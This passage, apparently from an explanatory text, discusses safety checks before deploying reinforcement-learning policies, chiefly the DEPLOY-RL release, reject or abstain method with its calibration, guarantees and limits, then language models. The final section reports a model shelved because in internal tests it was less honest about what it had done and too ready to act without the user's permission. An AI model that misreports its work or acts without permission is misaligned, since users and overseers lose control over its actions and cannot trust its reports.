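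In this example, a score of 0 wastes a round but does no other harm, because only the best policy found counts. This is reasonable in a simulator but not in a hospital. The method also favors policies that might be very good, whereas the safety test accepts only those that are unlikely to be bad. A hospital could use the method only to choose among policies that had already passed a safety check, and would need to repeat the check after each round of training because training changes the policy.

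### DEPLOY-RL: release, reject or abstain

*DEPLOY-RL*, the check for industrial controllers mentioned earlier, can deploy a policy, reject it, or abstain. If it abstains, the present conventional controller keeps running the process.

The check first tests the policy in a simulator under sensor noise, delays and other stresses, concentrating on conditions near the point where it starts to fail. A neural network then computes a risk score p̂ between 0 and 1 from the results. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the conditions expected in normal operation.

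The network may underestimate the risk, so the method measures its errors on 500 other policies, called *calibration policies*, whose safety it determines by further simulation. A safe policy has an error of 0. An unsafe one has an error of 1 − p̂, so an unsafe policy with a risk score of 0.7 has an error of 0.3. The method sorts the 500 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 451st as a safety margin q. The decision is then

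$$\text{Decision}=\begin{cases}\text{deploy} & \text{if }\hat p+q\le\varepsilon\\ \text{reject} & \text{if }\hat p>\varepsilon\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with ε = 0.05. If q is 0.02, the method deploys a policy with a risk score of 0.01, abstains at 0.04 and rejects at 0.10.

The method can deploy a policy only if q is at most 0.05, because p̂ cannot be negative. This requires at least 451 of the 500 errors to be 0.05 or less. If 50 or more calibration policies are unsafe but have risk scores below 0.95, the method therefore cannot deploy any new policy, however safe it is.

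This condition is hard to meet when many policies are unsafe. In the comparison, 29% of PPO's policies failed when run without any check. If the same share of the calibration policies were unsafe, the network would have to give at least two-thirds of the unsafe ones a risk score of 0.95 or more. If fewer than 10% were unsafe, q would be zero and the calibration would add no safety margin.

The method guarantees that the probability of a policy being both unsafe and deployed is at most 10%. Like δ, this does not limit the share of deployed policies that are unsafe. If the method deployed only a fifth of all policies, half of those could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. If fewer than 10% of all policies were unsafe, deploying every one would also satisfy it.

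The measured results are better than the guarantee. On a simulated paper mill and a standard simulated chemical plant, 4.4% of the policies deployed under *DEPLOY-RL* were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for a rival check that combined several neural networks. *DEPLOY-RL* also reached a definite decision on 89% of policies, compared with 80% for the rival. When the researchers adjusted every method to decide 85% of cases, the error rates were 4.8% for *DEPLOY-RL* and 7.2% for the best rival. Without the option to abstain, *DEPLOY-RL*'s error rate rose to 16.4%.

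All of this evidence comes from simulators, and the guarantee applies only if operating conditions match those used for calibration. A 10% mismatch raised the error rate to 7.2%. A 30% mismatch raised it to 19.4%, or to 9.2% with regular recalibration. The researchers therefore advise running a policy in shadow mode as well.

The guarantee also assumes that the policies are *exchangeable*, meaning that the new policy is like another random draw from the pool that supplied the calibration policies. That pool came from 18 hyperparameter combinations, each trained with 28 random seeds. An operator who tries many settings and submits the best result breaks this assumption, and *DEPLOY-RL* lists this selection bias among the violations. The 2015 safety test avoids the problem by keeping its test data separate.

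*DEPLOY-RL* needs about 152 simulated runs to search for a policy's weak points, not counting calibration. Calibrating on 500 policies in 500 conditions each, as the researchers suggest, takes another 250,000 runs. That is feasible for a factory with a fast, accurate simulator, but a hospital without one could not use the method.

### Language models

Companies that train language models by reinforcement learning also have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to replace the old one. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks, but in internal tests it was less honest about what it had done and too ready to act without the user's permission. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After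 Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. Importance weighting of old conversations would help little with such decisions because a reply consists of many *tokens* (words or parts of words), each of which adds a factor to the weight. If each token multiplies the mean squared weight by only 1.01, then for a reply of 1,000 tokens it is about 21,000, and 21,000 old replies provide roughly as much information as one from the new model. OpenAI instead replays recent conversations by removing the old model's reply, having the new model write another, and counting the failures. In tests with GPT-5 models, this correctly predicted whether error rates would rise or fall 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. But a replay cannot show how the user would have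 responded to the new reply, which matters in long conversations. OpenAI also acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot repeat the test because the conversations are private.
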